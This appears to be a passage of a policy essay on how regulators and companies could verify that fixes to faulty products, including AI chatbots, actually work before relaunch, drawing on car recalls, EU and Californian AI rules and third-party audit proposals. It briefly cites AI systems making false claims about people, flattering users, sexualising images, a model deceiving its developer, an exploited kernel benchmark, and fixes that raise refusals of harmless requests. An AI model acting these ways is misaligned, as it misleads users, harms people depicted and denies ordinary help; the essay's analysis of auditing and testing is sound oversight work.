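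The second requirement is meant to prevent over-correction. Suppose the software in a glucose monitor misses some dangerously low readings, and the manufacturer makes the alarm more sensitive. The new version might catch every low reading but wake the patient with four false alarms a night, until the patient switches the alarm off. To comply, the manufacturer would have to consider both the false alarms and the missed readings.

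The weakness is that the manufacturer does the checking and keeps the records. FDA inspectors can read them, but patients and outside researchers usually can't. Despite their name, the "effectiveness checks" in device recalls confirm that customers received the notice and acted on it, so they are closer to Tesla's completion reports than to a test of the repair.

A well-known correction to health software shows what a before-and-after comparison can look like, although it came from research and not from an FDA case. In *Science* in 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues described an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It used each patient's predicted cost as a measure of need. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores than their health justified.

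The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own records of about 3.7 million patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers and the company then changed the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

This comparison has a baseline, uses the same measure for both versions and addresses the cause. People outside the company found the fault, and the company confirmed it on much more data. But the calculation used past records, so it can't show how many more Black patients received extra care once hospitals used a corrected version.

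### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT there. The order followed a leak of some users' conversation titles and payment details, but the Garante also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no apparent legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. European privacy law requires personal data to be accurate, and the Garante objected that ChatGPT's answers about people were sometimes false.

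On 11 April, the authority set out what OpenAI had to do, with most of the deadlines at the end of the month. OpenAI had to:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data to train its models
- rely on consent or "legitimate interest" as its legal basis, and no longer on its contract with users
- let people object to the use of their data, whether or not they used ChatGPT
- let people have false information about themselves corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible
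- ask users their age at once, and plan a proper system of age verification
- run a publicity campaign in the Italian media.

ChatGPT returned on 28 April. OpenAI had expanded its privacy notice, added a form for objections, and asked users in Italy to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent. The Garante welcomed these measures and continued its investigation.

An official could check most of the conditions by opening the website, for example to see whether the notice was there and whether the form accepted objections. But some checks were shallow. A child could get past the age question by giving a false answer, which is why the authority had asked for a stronger age check later.

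Unlike the other complaints, the one about false answers concerned the model. OpenAI said it could not correct such errors at the time and offered to erase the information instead. The Garante accepted this as enough for ChatGPT to return. It does not appear to have measured how often ChatGPT made false statements about people before or after the suspension. Officials could have run a basic test at little cost by asking ChatGPT for the birthplace and occupation of several hundred people with public records, then repeating the questions in May.

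The problem did not disappear. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint in Norway on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his own children. The Italian regulator had objected to this kind of error in its order two years earlier, though one case doesn't show how often such errors occur.

In December 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month publicity campaign. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a proper legal basis, had not been open enough with users, had failed to report the data leak to the authority and had not adequately checked users' ages. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

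The Italian authority let ChatGPT back long before it decided whether OpenAI had broken the law, and the court then cancelled the fine. Neither the fine nor the appeal involved testing whether ChatGPT had become more accurate about people.

### What the regulators needed

Regulators checked the cars most thoroughly because NHTSA had a specific defect to investigate. Waymo had described one behaviour in writing and given a date by which every car would have the remedy, so anyone could check later incidents against that claim. In its order, the Italian regulator also cited ChatGPT's false answers, but it set no target for reducing them.

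NHTSA also has a standing order that requires companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving. Most of the 20 crashes in repaired Teslas reached the agency this way. Crashes are also harder to hide than false answers in a private chat, because they leave a damaged car and often a police report.

In Austin, the decisive evidence came from cameras that the school district had bought to catch ordinary drivers. Waymo could not choose which buses carried them or which incidents they recorded. Few chatbots are monitored in a comparable way, although researchers could observe part of Grok's output through its public replies on X.

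NHTSA can return to a case after accepting a remedy. It closed an investigation of Tesla's Smart Summon, which moves a car without a driver in it, after Tesla had sent out six updates. The agency wrote that closing the case "does not constitute a finding that a safety-related defect does not exist", according to Dashboard Symbols' *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026). The governments that lifted their bans on Grok kept a similar power to return to the case.

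These powers work slowly. NHTSA took more than four years to close an inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, and then cited a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the safety board's final report to take 12 to 24 months. By then, Waymo may have replaced the software several times.

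Regulators also tend to accept a remedy formally first and question it later. Waymo's recall was formally complete on the day the company filed its report, based on a validation whose results it did not publish. NHTSA opened its query into that remedy almost a year after the last car received it, when another school year had begun.

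## What a credible standard for relaunching an AI product would require

NHTSA can check whether a car repair worked. Most of the main rules written for AI require a company to correct a fault and report it, but not to show that the correction worked.

### What existing rules require

The EU AI Act's main rule on repairs applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes software for hiring and credit decisions. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider with reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the system is also dangerous, the provider must investigate the causes and tell the authorities what was wrong and what action it took. It does not have to send them evidence that the correction worked. A provider whose fix fails is still breaking the law, but someone has to discover the failure before the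 law can be enforced.

In July 2026 the European Union postponed this duty through a law called the Digital Omnibus. The duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Gemini's image generator and Microsoft Recall would probably not count as high-risk.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* describes a related rule that requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and some other cases. They must then investigate and take corrective action. Until they tell the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This could help preserve the old version, which a tester needs as a baseline. The rule formally took effect in August 2026, but it will have little force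 until the definition of "high-risk" applies.

The Omnibus also strengthened the EU's AI Office. The office now supervises most AI products built on their maker's own general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT, and AI built into very large online platforms, such as Grok on X. It can order access to a system, appoint independent auditors and make a company's promises legally binding. If the office finds that a company broke the law, the company must send it "a description of the measures it has taken". The office can therefore arrange an independent retest, but it is not required to.

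The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals with incidents in more detail. The code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The part on serious incidents, in the institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

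A company that follows the code reports a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and updates the report at least every four weeks. Within 60 days of resolving the incident, it files a final report that includes a root cause analysis, the inputs involved and any safeguards that failed. But under the code, an incident counts as "resolved" once the company has adopted corrective measures, whether or not they have worked. The company must also consider incidents in its continuing risk assessments, which could lead to a test of the fix, but it can file the final report without passing one.

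The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which covers advanced AI models, requires even less after a failure. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The report must give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, but it need not cover the repair.

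The definition is also narrow. It covers deaths or injuries after somebody steals a model or the developer loses control of it, some cases where a model deceives its developer, and "catastrophic" harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage. ChatGPT's flattery and Grok's pictures would almost certainly not qualify. New York and Illinois have also enacted transparency and incident-reporting laws for advanced models, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's.

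The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, on how organisations manage AI, comes closest to requiring proof that a fix worked. Cyberday's *10.2*, a compliance vendor's summary of the relevant clause, says that an organisation must find the root cause of a problem, check for similar weaknesses elsewhere, correct the problem, validate that the remedy was effective and document the outcome. Another vendor, ISMS.online, describes the clause similarly. But adopting the standard is generally voluntary, and neither summary mentions publishing the results, so a company could apparently comply by testing a fix thoroughly without showing customers the results.

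### Flaw reports and protection for testers

Outsiders found many of the failures described earlier, including the exploit in Sakana's kernels and Kumma's sexual conversations. A flaw-reporting system would give outsiders somewhere to send their findings and commit the company to answering.

Some channels for outside reports already exist. Companies that follow the EU code must tell users and other outsiders about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents. California must let the public report critical safety incidents, but its Office of Emergency Services has to review only the reports from developers and "may" review the others. Neither system seems suited to someone with 30 prompts for which Gemini draws historical figures inaccurately, because the harm is too small.

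A broader system could accept any failure that somebody else can reproduce. Each report would need to list the version and surface tested, the prompts used, and the number of attempts and failures. Bug bounty programmes already do this for security flaws. But Microsoft closed Alexander Hagenah's report on Recall without accepting it as a vulnerability, so testers also need to be free to publish after a reasonable wait.

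Testers who publish their findings could lose their accounts or face a lawsuit if a company's terms forbid attempts to get round its safeguards. Some tests may also break the criminal law. The Reuters reporters could test Grok on photographs of themselves, but an ordinary tester has no comparable way to find out whether it will sexualise a picture of a child.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends "safe harbors", legal protections for people who test AI systems in good faith. It would limit them to auditors who follow established good practice, and it warns against creating a gap in which nobody is liable for harm. The main difficulty is deciding how broad the protection should be. If it is too broad, someone caught making abusive pictures could claim to be a researcher, and if it is too narrow, it will not cover a volunteer like the one who caught Sakana's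 error.

### Proposals for independent audits

Audits have more political support than they did a few years ago. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes calls by policymakers, industry leaders and advocates for independent assessment. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that requires major developers of advanced AI to have annual independent audits, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

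California followed in September with two laws, one setting criteria for organisations that verify AI systems and the other creating a register of auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that from January 2029 only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", which means an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A consumer group that buys a teddy bear and tests it by talking to it would probably not need to register, but a covered audit might not include that kind of test.

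OpenAI supported both Californian laws. One of its top executives endorsed a plan for compulsory third-party safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* argues for audits and compares AI auditors to accounting firms. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's laws, arguing that the state was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, which could leave companies with conflicting rules.

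A bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, but also freeze state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the bill within hours. Their rejection doesn't show that they opposed the audits.

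Audits on a fixed schedule are poorly suited to relaunches. Kumma was back on sale 12 days after PIRG's report, so even an audit every six months would probably have missed the decision to bring it back. Brundage and colleagues propose continuous automated monitoring, along with reviews triggered by events such as serious incidents and new releases.

They also define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge one system. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but this is not yet feasible. The lowest level may be enough to test whether a relaunched chatbot still insults people. Checking the company's explanation for the insults would usually take more access, because the evidence is in training records and internal messages.

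These proposals come from people with relevant experience, including Steven Adler, who questioned whether OpenAI's rollback had fixed ChatGPT. Some contributors work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and those organisations could gain work if audits became compulsory.

Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, raises the more basic problem that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This is a serious objection to certifying a whole company as safe. It matters less for a relaunch, where the auditor already knows what went wrong and has to check whether it still happens.

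### A standard assembled from these parts

No law or published standard combines all of the requirements below. They draw on the existing rules, the audit proposals and the lessons of past relaunches, and the numbers are suggestions.

| Requirement | Minimum evidence | Lighter version for a small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Definition and baseline | A published definition with borderline examples, and the old version's failure rate | The same definition, with a smaller baseline test |
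| Stated cause | An explanation, with a test of what happens when the suspected cause is removed | The likeliest explanation, marked as untested |
| Known and held-out inputs | Results for both sets on the old and new versions, with repeated runs | Fewer prompts and a more modest claim |
| Every surface | A separate result for each surface that is open | A full test of one surface and spot checks of the rest |
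| Harmless requests | The share refused or distorted, before and after the fix | About 100 harmless requests on related subjects |
| Independent retest before full return | Published findings from a tester who chose the prompts | A short retest by a university or consumer group |
| Staged return | Written stages, and a failure rate that stops the return | One limited stage with one stopping rule |
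| Later failure rates | Quarterly figures for a year | Figures after one month and six months |
| Fresh test after a change | A full retest after any significant change to the model, system prompt or filter | An automatic rerun of the most important prompts |

Suppose the company whose chatbot called islanders thieves wants to meet this standard. Before changing anything, it saves the faulty version and publishes its definition of a failure, which is any reply that attributes a bad trait to islanders in general, jokes included. Publishing the definition first stops the company from deciding later that the jokes don't count. It then runs 3,000 prompts through the saved version and finds 120 such replies, a baseline of 4%.

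Next, the company looks for the cause, because the cause suggests where else the fault may appear. If an instruction in the app's system prompt was responsible, other surfaces may be unaffected. If the training text was responsible, every surface is suspect, and the chatbot may also insult other groups that the same pages describe. A company that can't find the cause should say so, so that testers know to search more widely.

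The company then tests its fix. The failure rate falls from 4% to 0.1% on the prompts it used to develop the fix, but only to 1% on held-out prompts. The company should publish both figures, because the gap shows that the fix works much better on familiar prompts than on new ones.

The company may also find that 0.2% of the app's replies insult islanders, compared with 3% of replies through the developer interface. With separate figures, it can repair the interface, close it or warn the firms that depend on it.

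Testing whether the fix made the chatbot less useful involves asking it for island recipes, holiday advice and stories with an islander as the hero. If the share of these requests that it refuses has risen from 1% to 12%, the company achieved part of the improvement by making the product less useful to the people it insulted. Readers need to know both the size of the improvement and the rise in refusals to decide whether the fix was worthwhile.

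The independent retest should come before the full relaunch, since otherwise the public would be the first outsiders to test the fix. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors set their own measures and criteria, because a company that chooses its own tests can unintentionally avoid its product's weak points. They would let the company correct factual errors in the audit report but not influence its conclusions.

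Even a good retest will miss some of what users do, so the company should relaunch the product in stages. Suppose that after more work its tests show insults in 0.1% of conversations about islanders, and that it considers 0.5% unacceptable. It opens the chatbot to a small group until they have had 2,000 such conversations, and halts the relaunch if six or more contain an insult. If failures are independent, this rule will halt the relaunch about 2% of the time when the true rate is 0.1%, and about 93% of the time when it is 0.5%. The company has to publish the rule in advance because, after months of work and lost sales, it will be tempted to explain away insults that should halt the relaunch.

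Reports after the full return should use the same definition and give the number of relevant conversations as well as the number of failures. A fall in complaints might only mean that people have stopped asking about islanders. X's quarterly reports to Ofcom are a partial precedent, although they measure how quickly X reviews complaints rather than how often failures occur.

Finally, every test result needs an expiry condition. Brundage and colleagues note that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. California requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, but each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. Changing a relaunched product's system prompt can matter as much as changing its model, so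 either should trigger a new test. A firm that uses another company's model would need that company to announce changes in advance.

### How much to ask of small firms

The EU code lets small and medium-sized companies comply in simpler ways and may exempt them from some reporting. This is reasonable, because a firm with five employees can't run the same tests as Google. But a five-person toymaker may sell to thousands of children, so a firm's size is a poor guide to the harm its product could do.

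The lighter version therefore requires less testing but allows the firm only a weaker claim. After about 300 trials without a failure, for example, the firm could claim only that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. Where a single failure could be serious, as with sexual conversations in a toy, even a small firm should have to get an independent retest, which the model's supplier could help pay for. If nobody will pay, the firm can still sell the bear without the conversation feature.

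### Objections and replies

Companies might train their models on any public test, and some would do so by accident because models learn from text collected across the internet. The company should therefore publish its definition, method and a sample of questions, while an outside body keeps the rest secret and replaces them regularly. The EU code also mentions "canary strings", unique markers that let developers find test material and keep it out of their training data. Repeated attempts weaken even a secret test, so the company should have to report every one.

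Publishing details of a failure could also help people who want to cause it. The public needs the failure rates and the definition, but not the prompts that still make Grok undress strangers. California's law offers a model for withholding other sensitive details. A developer may redact a safety document to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must, as far as possible, describe what it removed and why, and it must keep the full version for five years. Brundage and colleagues suggest full reports for boards and, in some cases, regulators, and shorter ones for the public. A table of results by surface would still show abusers which surface is weakest, so the company should repair or close that surface before publishing the table.

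An urgent fix doesn't have to wait for all this evidence, because the standard applies to the full return of a product and to the claim that it is fixed. A company can still switch off a feature, roll back a model or install its best repair the same day. If the product has to stay in use, the company should call the repair temporary and publish the tests by a fixed date, perhaps within 30 days. Without a deadline, companies could avoid testing by calling every fix urgent. The decision is harder when some people depend on a withdrawn product, such as an app that describes the surroundings to blind users, because they have to go without it during testing. Those users could be the first to get the product back, if they want it and know about the fault.

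The objection that an auditor paid by the company isn't independent is largely right. An auditor who hopes for more work next year has a reason to be lenient, and a company can shop around for one who is. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want an oversight body for auditors, modelled on the one that supervises the accounting firms that audit American public companies, and an urgent search for other ways to pay auditors. The Digital Omnibus already contains one such way. The AI Office can appoint the auditors and recover its costs from a company that has broken the rules, so the company pays for auditors it did not choose. For voluntary relaunches, an industry fund could work the same way.

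The hardest objection to answer is that some failures, such as flattery, have no agreed measure. If two careful readers disagree about one reply in ten, a fall in sycophancy from 6% to 4% may depend on who marked the replies. The same readers should therefore mark replies from both versions without knowing which is which, and the company should publish how often they disagreed. The company can also make a narrower claim that is easier to check, such as that the chatbot now abandons a correct answer half as often when a user objects. These steps would not produce a single score for comparing ChatGPT with Claude, and a company could still pick the measure on which its product looks best. An independent tester using a different measure could expose that choice, but might also reach a different verdict on the fix.
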